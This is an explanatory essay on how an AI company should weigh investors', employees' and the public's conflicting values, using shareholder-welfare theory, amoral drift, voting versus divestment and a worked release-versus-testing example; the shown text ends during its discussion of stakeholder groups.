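# Whose Values an AI Company's Objective Should Encode When Its Stakeholders Disagree

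## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence usually say their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people can, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered its shares to the public with a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Hardly anyone objects to these aims, but investors, founders, employees, users and the wider public disagree about what follows from them, because "benefit humanity" does not specify how much risk a company may take to achieve the benefit, who may bear that risk, or how much profit the company should give up to reduce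 it.

People who could all sign the same statement about humanity still disagree over the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down but thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Watchdog groups have been asking for a slowdown for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the company's share-offering document and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whom Ortutay (2026) interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost the company money.

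More careful wording helps only a little. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* recounts that OpenAI's tax forms for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form it filed in late 2025 omitted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. The older version ranked safety and money in a way the newer one does not, but it did not specify a level of safety. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control, but somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough.

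The philosopher Travis LaCroix has an explanation for why such phrases stay vague. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until only abstractions like justice or welfare remain, which are too coarse to steer anything. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. The argument is about AI systems, but it applies equally well to a company's mission. It may understate how much people agree on, since nearly everyone would rule out a product sure to cause a catastrophe. People start to disagree when a product will probably be fine but might not be.

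### The company's objective and the model's objective

"Objective" can mean two things here. The company's objective is what its board pursues when it decides what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. The model's objective is what training pushes the AI system towards. Developers express it partly in a behaviour document, the written rules they train the model to follow, and partly in a training reward, a numerical score that rises when the model responds as they want.

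A training reward is always a stand-in for what people care about. LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Its purpose is to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so developers train it on past arrests. Arrests are a better record of where police have been than of where crime occurs. The software therefore sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, those officers make more arrests, and the new arrests go into the next round of training. Language models have a milder version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. LaCroix thinks this method, as usually practised, fits the model to average preferences and loses legitimate differences between groups.

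The company's objective shapes the model's objective because the company's managers choose the raters, approve the behaviour document, pick the scores that count as success and set the time for testing. Through these decisions, commercial pressure can also change what the model is willing to say. Kreps points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more guarded about dangerous questions, and asks whether the companies will rethink those guardrails as they compete with Chinese open-source models that answer more freely.

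Even so, a company can get one objective right and the other wrong. A well-intentioned board can approve a badly chosen reward. A model with a good behaviour document can still go on sale before anyone has tested it properly, because the board decides the release date and rules about the model's answers don't cover that decision.

Economists call this kind of problem a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), whose aims may differ or whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Shareholders hand the running of a company to its directors, and the company hands tasks to a model. LaCroix stresses that each handover can fail for lack of information even when the aims match, and that a model may suit one principal well and another badly. A model that does exactly what its developer wants benefits the public only if the developer wants the right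 things.

### Owners, directors and everyone else

A *shareholder* owns part of a company, which normally brings a claim on its profits and a vote on certain decisions. A share can carry one without the other. Under Anthropic's structure, an ordinary Class A share carries one vote, while Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, generally carry none. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally but no claim on profits. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights. Many future shareholders may never pick the stock themselves. Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and index funds and workplace pension plans could in time give ordinary savers a stake, as Revell (2026) noted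 in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*.

The *board* of directors oversees the company, appoints its chief executive and approves its largest decisions. Shareholders usually elect the board, but the big AI developers have different arrangements. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of directors, and at OpenAI, the nonprofit that oversees the business has the sole power to appoint directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026).

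Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, the legal obligation of people who manage others' affairs to act for them with loyalty and care. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts leave directors a good deal of room in meeting this duty, though people often take it as an order to maximise profit. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (2026), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore cite a 1968 Illinois case, *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, as an example. They explain that the court refused to review a director's decision where there was no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest.

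The duty is stricter when somebody offers to buy the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay also interviewed, imagines that Twitter's directors in 2022 thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum. In his view, refusing Musk's offer would still have breached their duty, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI both use, have more to weigh than price. OpenAI goes further in the language of its Charter, its published statement of principles, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But a fiduciary duty is ordinarily owed to identifiable people who can go to court over it, and humanity doesn't fit that description well.

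A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests a company's decisions affect, including investors, employees, users and the public. LaCroix instead uses "shareholders" for everyone who builds, deploys, uses or profits from a system, and "stakeholders" for the people it affects. The two groups overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious conflicts to arise where they do not.

Those conflicts are often about an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the decision-maker therefore has little financial reason to count. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Anthropic's share offering provides a newer example. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Most of the warnings, however, concern investors'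 money, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document contains little about the risks to everybody else. That is roughly what one should expect, since a prospectus is written for people who might buy the shares, but people who never own any can still lose from what the company does.

*Preference aggregation* means turning many people's preferences into one decision. The choice of method can change the decision even when the preferences stay the same. Suppose three people would accept at most a 0.1%, a 0.2% and a 3% chance of some disaster. The average is 1.1%, so a company that averages their limits may run a 1% risk, but a majority vote would reject that risk by two to one. People may also not know enough to have a firm preference. Hart and colleagues mention the proposal that Pfizer and Moderna share their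 COVID-19 vaccine patents with African countries, which won 27.3% and 24% of the shareholder votes, respectively. To judge it well, a shareholder needed some idea of how many lives it would save and how it would affect later research, and few investors have a reason to find out.

### Legitimacy

Somebody has to choose the method, and the people who lose out will want to know what gives the chooser that right. Hart and colleagues define legitimacy as the justified right to do something, above all to exercise power. They also describe it as the condition under which the people subject to that power have sufficient reason to accept it. They distinguish legitimacy from legality, since the law can protect unjustified power, and from popularity, since the public can support an authority without good reason. Still, they treat public unease as a fair proxy for missing legitimacy in the case they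 study. The absence of unease would be weaker evidence of legitimacy for a technology that few people understand.

Legitimacy comes in degrees, and political theorists trace it to three sources. *Input legitimacy* depends on who gets to decide, for instance one person or many. *Throughput legitimacy* depends on how they decide, especially whether the process is transparent, accountable and well informed. *Output legitimacy* depends on how good the results are. A government can gain considerable legitimacy from strong results alone, and Hart and colleagues give China during its years of rapid growth as an example. Democracies put more weight on input and throughput.

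Their own subject is the power of three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Together, the three hold about 22% of the typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms and cast about 29% of the votes at its meetings. After State Street, joined by the other two, campaigned against boards with too few women, 495 American companies added at least one female director. A government rule might have had the same effect, but a government would have had to follow a public procedure to make it.

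Such power affects two groups, so Hart and colleagues distinguish *internal legitimacy*, towards a fund's own investors, from *external legitimacy*, towards society at large. The groups overlap, and problems with one can lead to problems with the other. Florida's chief financial officer called it undemocratic for asset managers to use their power to influence society. He did not object to rich individuals doing the same, who at least spend their own money. Hart and colleagues take this as a sign that the public objects more when funds neglect their investors' views.

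The distinction also applies to an AI company, with one change of emphasis. Its investors chose, directly or through a fund, to risk their money. Most of the people an accident could hurt did not choose to be exposed to it, so the external question would remain open even if every shareholder approved.

### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company has finished a new model and can release it now, for a profit of $15 billion, or test it for six months first, for a profit of $10 billion. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would do $800 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $8 billion. Testing removes this risk. Total surplus is profit minus expected harm.

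| | Release now | Test for six months, then release |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0% |
| Expected harm to others | $8 billion | $0 |
| Total surplus | $7 billion | $10 billion |

A board that counts only profit releases now, because that earns $5 billion more than waiting. If it counts a dollar of harm to a stranger the same as a dollar of profit, it waits, because waiting leaves profit minus harm $3 billion higher.

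The example leaves out whatever users would gain from having the model six months sooner, and it puts a dollar figure on harms that might include deaths. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $800 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $8 billion, which many people would dispute. They might accept every number in the table and still hold that no private company may risk a disaster of that size. Early release also poses a problem for output legitimacy, because it turns out harmless 99 times in 100, so a good result is almost no evidence of whether the decision was good.

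Real companies face similar choices. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had inferred from the share-offering document that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The announcement counts against that reading, at least for a delay of weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's price is weak evidence of what a delay costs, but it is a reminder that safety and market value do not always conflict. In the invented company they conflict by $5 billion, because the objective makes a difference only when there is a conflict.

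The company's directors must first settle whether they may aim at anything beyond market value, meaning what the company's shares are worth. If they may not, they release the model and have no reason to consult anyone. If they may, someone must decide who has a say and how much weight each person's view gets. Those people may then disagree about whether the chance of an accident is really 1%, or about whether 1% is tolerable. It helps to separate these disagreements before asking for opinions, because evidence bears on them differently. The company can then collect informed views and combine them into a decision. It must turn the parts of that decision that concern the model's behaviour into rules that training can use, and something must hold the company to the whole decision if a rival releases a model first. Only then can shareholders and the public judge whether they have good reason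 to accept the result.

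## Deciding whether the objective should go beyond market value

The best-known case for directors pursuing only profit is *A Friedman doctrine*, by the Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1970). Friedman began from the premise that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the business needs is therefore spending the owners' money on a cause they did not choose. Friedman likened this to a tax, because the executive decides who pays, how much, and what the money is for, without the elections and courts that restrain a government when it taxes.

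Friedman also had practical doubts. Someone who knows how to make and sell a product may not know how to fight inflation or poverty. Shareholders would also probably fire an executive who gave away their profits. If they didn't, the share price would fall, and a new owner might take over and fire the executive.

The argument depends on whose money is being spent, so it has exceptions. Friedman had no objection to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, because the proprietor is spending their own money. People may also set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its managers should then pursue that aim. An AI company that told every investor about its mission before taking their money can partly rely on these exceptions. But Friedman objected to shareholders who campaign for a company to behave more responsibly, as some were then doing at General Motors, because they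 would make other shareholders pay for the cause against their will.

### Where profit and ethics cannot be separated

Shareholders who care about more than money lose nothing under Friedman's rule, as long as they can do good separately from the company. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, call this the Friedman separation theorem. Suppose a company's shareholders admire the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. The company could give it $1 million, or it could pay out the $1 million as dividends and let each shareholder donate as much or as little as they like. With dividends, the charity can still receive the same amount, and nobody has to support it unwillingly.

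People who give to charity individually tend to ignore how much others want it to succeed, so together they give too little. A vote that bound everyone would raise more. Hart and Zingales answer that a founder can do at least as well by setting up a separate foundation, so they are content to keep pure charity out of shareholder votes.

Friedman left other harms to government, and his rule would work if government were good enough. Suppose a regulator charged the hypothetical AI company $8 billion, equal to the expected harm, for releasing its model untested. Early release would bring in $7 billion after the charge, compared with $10 billion for waiting, so a board that cared only about profit would wait.

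Without such a charge, the separation fails whenever the profit and the harm come from the same act. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind mass shooters use. Shareholders who worry about shootings could donate their dividends to gun-control groups, but it might be much cheaper for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. For the separation to hold in general, individuals would need a way to reverse whatever the company does, and it is hard to imagine how they could reverse the drilling of an oil well.

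The AI company's shareholders are in the same position. They cannot use the extra $5 billion to undo an accident that has already happened. They could in principle pool $5 billion beforehand to pay the company to wait, but everyone who wanted this would prefer that others paid. If the company itself decides to wait, this free-rider problem disappears, because every shareholder bears the cost in proportion to their shares.

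Friedman argued that people who find governments too slow have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get undemocratically what they could not get democratically. Hart and Zingales reply that the company has no neutral option. If socially minded shareholders persuade it to wait, those who wanted the $5 billion lose out, and if the others persuade it to release, the socially minded do. A shareholder vote also addresses Friedman's worry about executives who spend other people's money on their own causes. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* (2017) puts the argument, asking shareholders does no damage because those who care only about profit will vote down anything that reduces it.

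A shareholder vote addresses the complaint about shareholders' money better than the complaint about democracy. Only people who own shares can vote, and most of the people an AI accident would hurt may own none.

### A model of shareholders who care about harm

Hart and Zingales keep Friedman's premise that managers work for the shareholders but change the assumption about what shareholders want. In their model, a company chooses between a dirty action, which earns profit D and does harm H to outsiders, and a clean action, which earns a smaller profit C and does no harm. Each shareholder has a social weight λ, which ranges from 0 (ignoring harm to others) to 1 (counting it as fully as profit).

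A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the company, and who feels responsible for the choice, compares what Hart and Zingales call *decision payoffs*. The decision payoff is a weighted average of the shareholder's own profit, with weight 1 − λ, and an equally large slice of the social surplus (profit minus harm), with weight λ:

Dirty: (1 − λ)αD + λα(D − H) = α(D − λH)

Clean: (1 − λ)αC + λαC = αC

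The shareholder votes for clean when C is greater than D − λH, which rearranges to

λ > (D − C) / H

or, in words, when λ exceeds the profit lost divided by the harm avoided. The fraction α cancels out, so a pensioner and a billionaire with the same λ vote the same way.

In their numerical example, the dirty action earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution, while the clean one earns $100 and causes none. The clean action is better for society, by $100 to $90, but a shareholder votes for it only if λ is above 50/60, or 5/6. A shareholder who counts a stranger's dollar as 80 cents still votes to pollute, because $150 minus 80% of $60 is $102, which is more than $100. By testing, the AI company gives up $5 billion of profit to avoid $8 billion of expected harm, so the threshold is 5/8, and the same shareholder would vote to test.

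The model also implies that no shareholder, however altruistic, votes for an option that earns less profit and leaves society worse off. If the chance of the accident were 0.5% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $4 billion, less than the $5 billion cost of waiting, and even a shareholder with λ = 1 would vote to release. If the chance were 2%, the threshold would fall to 5/16. Charity is a borderline case. When a company gives away $5 million to do $5 million of good, the threshold is exactly 1, so Friedman's conclusion about charity holds in the model.

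Hart and Zingales also assume that once the choice is over, shareholders care only about the money. Their *final payoff* is αD or αC, with no guilt about harm done and no satisfaction from harm avoided. This is meant to describe a familiar kind of person, who pays full price for tobacco shares and holds them through a pension fund without worrying about it, but might vote against selling cigarettes to children if asked.

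### Takeovers pull towards profit and votes need not

Suppose the AI company's board plans to test the model first, and most shareholders have a λ above 5/8 and agree. If the model is the company's only asset, its shares are worth $10 billion in total. A bidder with λ = 0 offers to buy any shares at a $12 billion valuation. The bidder also announces that if it buys more than half the shares, the remaining shareholders will have to sell at an $11 billion valuation.

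A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company can sell to the bidder for $12,000. If the bid fails, the shares will be worth $10,000, so a shareholder who sold can buy them back and keep the difference. If the bid succeeds, holding out brings in $11,000, so selling is better in either case. A holding this small will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds, so the shareholder feels almost no responsibility for the harm, and the λ term drops out of the calculation. Every small shareholder can reason this way. They all sell, the bidder releases the model untested, and the company is worth $15 billion to someone who paid at most $12 billion for it. A majority of the old shareholders would have voted against this.

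The reverse takeover does not happen. A socially minded buyer would have to pay at least $15 billion for a company that is about to release its model untested. Testing would reduce the company's value to $10 billion, so the buyer would lose at least $5 billion. In the 2017 model the buyer gets no satisfaction from the harm avoided, so the bid isn't worth making. Even a buyer who did get some satisfaction would rather let another altruist take the loss. Takeovers therefore turn clean companies into dirty ones much more readily than the other way round, and public companies come to ignore harms that their own shareholders would vote to avoid, a process Hart and Zingales call *amoral drift*.

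A shareholder vote has no such bias. A vote matters only when it breaks a tie, so a sensible voter chooses as if the decision were theirs alone, and therefore feels responsible for the outcome. The result then depends on the shareholder with the median λ. The AI company tests if the median is 0.7 and releases if it is 0.5, in which case the shareholders who wanted to test have lost fairly.

Hart and Zingales admit that American law has blocked the simplest form of this takeover. Delaware courts have made it difficult to pay holdouts much less, and the poison pill, a common defence, in effect forces a bidder to win a vote first. The hedge funds that now press companies for change usually buy a small stake and need other shareholders' votes. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the trust and the nonprofit that choose directors are a further obstacle.

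Drift toward maximising market value can continue without takeover bids if directors and fund managers believe the law requires them to maximise it. Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, said Delaware law left him no alternative. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law. In 2016 Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, said investors like his firm had only one responsibility, "to maximize return". Hart and Zingales quote him as evidence of how far the norm had spread. They also cite research by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, who found that privately held companies do more to curb pollution than publicly traded ones. That fits the theory, although private and public companies differ in other ways too.

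OpenAI may have faced similar pressure without any bid for its shares. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the reversal to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It presents the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the reversal was meant to stop Altman from leaving for Microsoft with key staff. A rival that can hire a company's staff gets much of what a takeover would bring without buying any shares, so a poison pill is no defence against it.

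Still, the case is weaker evidence for amoral drift than it looks. Employees who backed Altman may have thought the board had misjudged him, in which case their support is little evidence of how they weighed profit against harm. Fried and Reiter, in a paper reported on by Governance Intelligence, argue that people have paid too little attention to the opposite of drift towards profit at OpenAI and Anthropic, the risk that directors insulated from investors will sacrifice too much profit to the mission.

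### Voting compared with selling

Investors who dislike what a company does can also sell their shares. Economists call this "exit" and call voting or complaining "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two and concludes that voting is usually more effective.

In the 2017 version, shareholders count only a fraction of the harm, equal to the fraction of the company they own. The later paper first drops this assumption, which it calls ad hoc, and lets shareholders weigh their own loss against the whole effect on everybody else. For the AI company, a shareholder who owns 10% would lose $500 million by waiting. Outsiders would avoid $8 billion in expected harm and the other shareholders would lose $4.5 billion, a net gain to others of $3.5 billion. This shareholder votes to test if λ, the weight they give to the effect on others, is above 0.5/3.5, or one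 seventh. The threshold is lower for shareholders with smaller holdings.

| Share of the company owned | That shareholder's loss from waiting | λ needed to vote for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | 0.625 |
| 10% | $500 million | 0.143 |
| 1% | $50 million | 0.016 |
| One millionth | $5,000 | 0.0000017 |

For investors who spread their money thinly over the whole market, almost any concern for others is enough to make them vote for the option that leaves society better off. If most shareholders are like this, that option wins a majority vote. Hart and Zingales find the same pattern in an example about Costco's use of antibiotics in chickens, where the level of concern needed is 2/5 with three equal shareholders and about 0.02 with a hundred.

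Large shareholders have a stronger financial reason than small ones to oppose preventing harm. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont had to choose between burning a toxic waste called PFOA and letting it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned roughly 20% of DuPont, so burning would have cost the family $3.8 million, and it would have favoured pollution if its λ was below about 0.01. Burning would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues stress that the calculation is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. Still, it suggests that big shareholders, whom finance textbooks tend to praise for keeping managers in line, may be the wrong people to decide about harm to others. Whatever their intentions,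 founders and early backers with large stakes in an AI company fall into that group.

The very low thresholds are less trustworthy if people's concern does not grow with the size of the harm. Broccardo and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion, but cite experimental evidence that it may not. They also assume that voters count the cost to their fellow shareholders. If small investors counted only the harm avoided, they would vote for safety measures that cost more than they were worth. For instance, they might make the AI company wait even when the chance of an accident was 0.5%.

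Selling shares works less well than voting because somebody has to buy them. When socially minded investors sell a dirty company's shares, the price dips, and less scrupulous investors buy, pushing the price most of the way back up. In the model, if a fifth of investors refuse to hold dirty companies, share values fall by only a fifth of what it would cost a company to clean up, which gives managers little reason to change. If every company faced the AI company's choice between $5 billion of profit and $8 billion of harm, and even the most socially minded investors had a λ below about 0.47, nobody would sell and no company would change. A vote for change would succeed if a majority of investors had a λ just above zero. Selling also transfers votes to the investors who care least about the harm.

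Voting's advantage over selling depends on most shareholders having some concern for others. If most have a λ of exactly zero, the vote fails, and selling does at least as well and sometimes better. Broccardo and colleagues grant that a campaign of public departures can keep an issue in the news and change minds, which their model leaves out. The evidence they review mostly supports their view about share prices. One study found that divestment from apartheid South Africa had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Consumer boycotts have done better, perhaps because of the bad publicity. In another study, 24 out of 90 were at least partly successful. The proportion of environmental and social proposals that won a majority of shareholder votes rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in 2021.

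Workers can leave too. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by employees to work better than one by customers where skilled people are hard to replace. The Altman affair showed that AI researchers are hard to replace, but also that staff may use the threat of leaving to overrule a board as well as to make it more careful.

Companies in the United States have often kept shareholder proposals off the ballot by arguing that they concern ordinary business, which is how Walmart avoided a vote on guns. An AI model's release date also sounds like ordinary business. Hart and Zingales would instead allow a vote when the company has a comparative advantage, meaning that it can do something about the problem that shareholders cannot easily do themselves. The release date passes that test because only the company can postpone it.

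### How much depends on feeling responsible

The 2017 model assumes that people count harm only when they feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales give the example of someone who may pick up litter they dropped but walks past litter a stranger dropped. As evidence, they cite experiments on giving. In one, half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. Both results suggest that people avoid moral choices they might have made generously if forced to choose, which is roughly what a shareholder does by selling to the bidder. Neither experiment involved shares, so they are weak evidence of how shareholders would behave in a takeover.

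Hart and Zingales consider people who demand more of themselves. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would feel as guilty about harm they failed to prevent as about harm they caused, and might buy a dirty company to clean it up. But if guilt is still proportional to the stake they already hold, the purchase makes sense only when the profit lost is less than that stake times λ times the harm. For the AI company, even someone with λ = 1 would already need to own more than five eighths of the shares, and a person with that many could usually just tell the board to wait. Amoral drift largely survives, because small shareholders would still sell to the profit-minded bidder, each correctly believing that their own sale changes nothing.

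Amoral drift would not occur among followers of Kant, who act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. They would consider what would happen if all shareholders sold, and with λ = 1 they would refuse every bid that made society worse off. Hart and Zingales reply that such people would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car, so assuming that people behave this way would mean discarding most of economics along with amoral drift. This is a fair reply for a theory of public companies with millions of shareholders. It is weaker for a young AI company with a few dozen investors, each of whom may know that their decision counts.

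### When the harm reaches the shareholders themselves

The pollution in the 2017 model harms only other people, but an AI catastrophe might harm investors too. An investor with shares in the whole market would lose money if an accident at one company damaged the others, and a sufficiently bad accident could kill the investor.

Research on *universal ownership* examines the first possibility by studying investors so diversified that one company's harm lowers the profits of others they own. Suppose that a quarter of the harm from the AI accident would fall on other companies, and that an index-fund investor owns the same small fraction of each of them as of the AI company. Of the $8 billion in expected harm, $2 billion would then fall on companies the investor partly owns. Counting that loss, waiting costs the investor a share of $3 billion instead of $5 billion and spares other people $6 billion,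 so the 2017 threshold drops from 5/8 to 1/2. If other companies bore more than five eighths of the harm, waiting would pay even for an investor who cared about nobody else. Broccardo and colleagues accept this logic but set it aside because they are also interested in harm to people who own nothing.

Danger to life changes the calculation further, but how much depends on the size of a shareholder's stake. A person who owns a millionth of the AI company gains $5,000 from early release, and few people would accept a 1% chance of an accident that kills everyone for that amount. A founder who owns a tenth of the company gains $500 million, and some people would take that risk. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks suggests that the case is not far-fetched, even if the accident in the original example is much smaller.

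Self-interest therefore gives small, diversified investors a reason to look beyond one company's profit. But it doesn't fully protect everyone else, because investors' portfolios contain little of what people in poor countries stand to lose. Hart and Zingales also note that people who own every company in an industry may want those companies to compete less, which could allow more time for testing but also raise prices.

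### Whether several objectives amount to none

Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard, accepted that a company must look after its employees, customers and neighbours but still wanted a single measure of success. *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2002) argues that a manager who has to serve many groups, with no rule for trading one off against another, has no principled way to decide. Such a manager is also difficult to criticise, since nearly any decision will look good on some measure. Jensen was criticising the balanced scorecard, a management tool that can easily contain two dozen measures and "gives no score". Jensen's alternative, *enlightened value maximization*, tells managers to treat stakeholders well whenever this raises the firm's long-run value, and to settle every conflict by that standard.

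If a company is valuable enough, protecting its long-run value can be sufficient reason to delay a risky release. Suppose the accident would also destroy the AI company, a loss that the original numbers leave out. If the company is worth $300 billion, a 1% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $3 billion, which is less than the $5 billion gain from early release. If it is worth $600 billion, the expected cost is $6 billion, and the board should wait for its shareholders' sake alone. But the harm to others doesn't affect this calculation, which would come out the same if the accident did $8 trillion of damage, because a company can't lose more than it has.

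Jensen's objection is strong against a mission to benefit humanity, which doesn't specify how much profit to give up for safety. It is weaker against shareholder welfare, because λ sets that exchange rate. A board told to use λ = 0.7 would subtract 70 cents from profit for every dollar of expected harm and maximise the result, which is $9.4 billion for early release and $10 billion for waiting. Hart and Zingales propose something similar for mutual funds. A "light green" fund would back any climate proposal that cost up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, and a "dark green" fund would go up to $200.

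The weak point is the estimate of harm. A manager who wants to release can lower the estimated chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%, and the same board, using the same λ, will then find that release is the better option. Share prices can be wrong too, but managers don't set them directly. Hart and Zingales call shareholder welfare a "very slippery concept to define and measure", and concede that market value may be the best available objective where shareholders differ widely in their social preferences. Even so, the law has long allowed for more than one objective. *We Need to Move Beyond Profit Maximization to Plural Business Purposes* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that much of American business law has resisted attempts to reduce it to profit, even though that idea was dominant for decades.

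### Preferences that should not count, and people who do not vote

Some critics accept that shareholders care about more than money but deny that this settles what a company should do. Santiago Mejia (2021) objects to Hart and Zingales's suggestion that a tobacco company might poll its investors on whether to sell to children. He argues that no poll result could make the sales acceptable. Shareholders may not sell tobacco to children themselves, so they may not appoint someone to do it for them, and an executive told to do so has a duty to resist. In his view, executives should pursue only those shareholder preferences that are ethically permissible. Mejia and Bonaldi (2025) extend this criticism in *Maximizing shareholder welfare* and propose principles that any objective centred on shareholders would have to meet.

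The obvious reply, following Friedman, is that someone has to decide which preferences are permissible, and if the board does, executives are again imposing their own values with other people's money. Mejia proposes that the board rely on norms it can justify publicly and take advice from committees that include outsiders and have real power. On questions where reasonable people disagree, such as abortion, Mejia agrees with Hart and Zingales that managers should defer to shareholders.

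It is unclear whether the AI company's choice is a matter of clear wrongdoing or of reasonable disagreement. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to harm others, but nearly everyone also accepts some risk to strangers, for instance by driving. If taking a 1% chance of an $800 billion disaster is clearly wrong, shareholders have nothing to vote on and the company must test. If people can reasonably disagree about it, shareholders may decide, and Mejia's amendment changes nothing. The amendment helps most with cases that hardly anybody would defend in public.

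A more direct way to go beyond market value is to count the people the company affects whether or not any shareholder cares about them. Shareholder welfare includes harm to a stranger only through shareholders' λ. If a sole owner has a λ of 0.5, the AI company treats $8 billion of expected harm as $4 billion and releases the model. *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, published in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, criticizes the conventional objective along these lines. It takes the utilitarian view that institutions should produce as much welfare as possible for everyone, finds the usual arguments that shareholder wealth serves this end weak, and recommends a refined stakeholder theory instead.

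Hart and Zingales defend giving the votes to shareholders because they are the most exposed of the groups a company deals with. Workers, customers and lenders have contracts, and workers and customers can also go elsewhere. Shareholders get whatever is left over, and can escape a badly run company only by selling at a low price. This reasonably explains why a car manufacturer's shareholders elect its board, but it doesn't cover someone on the other side of the world who is injured in an AI accident, never signed a contract with the company and can't leave. Hart and Zingales do allow that founders sometimes give votes to other groups that contracts protect poorly.

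They could also answer that it makes no difference in practice, because small, diversified shareholders with any concern for others would vote for the option that is best for society. That is true in the model, where everybody knows the size of the harm and cares equally about all its victims. Broccardo and colleagues doubt that people care equally, since they tend to care more about their own community than about the rest of the world. An AI company whose shareholders mostly live in rich countries could hold a fair vote and still give too little weight to harm elsewhere.

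## Deciding who has a say and how much it weighs

At least eight groups have some claim to a say in whether the AI company releases its model now or tests it first. The four grounds for these claims are owning the company, contributing to it, having a right to refuse a risk, and having something to gain or lose from the decision.

| Group | Main ground for a say | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investors | Ownership | They can lose only what they paid, while an accident can cost others more |
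| Savers who invest through funds | Ownership, at one remove | A fund manager usually casts their votes |
| Founders | Ownership and contribution | Large stakes make caution expensive for them |
| Employees | Contribution | Their wealth may depend on the share price |
| Users | Contribution as customers, and being affected | They can leave, and they may want the model early |
| Citizens of the home country | Consent, through their government | They are a small part of the people at risk |
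| People elsewhere | Being affected | They have no vote in the home country and often no contract with the company |
| Future people | Being affected | Nobody can ask them |

An AI company's owners can include people who save through index funds as well as direct investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company. If index funds came to hold 5% of it, their savers would have a $50 billion stake and would gain and lose with the share price just as direct investors do.

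Founders and employees build the product, but language models also learn from text and pictures that other people made, and LaCroix objects that developers have often used this material without consent or payment. If work on the model earns a say, the people who made the training data have a claim too, though nobody could list them all.

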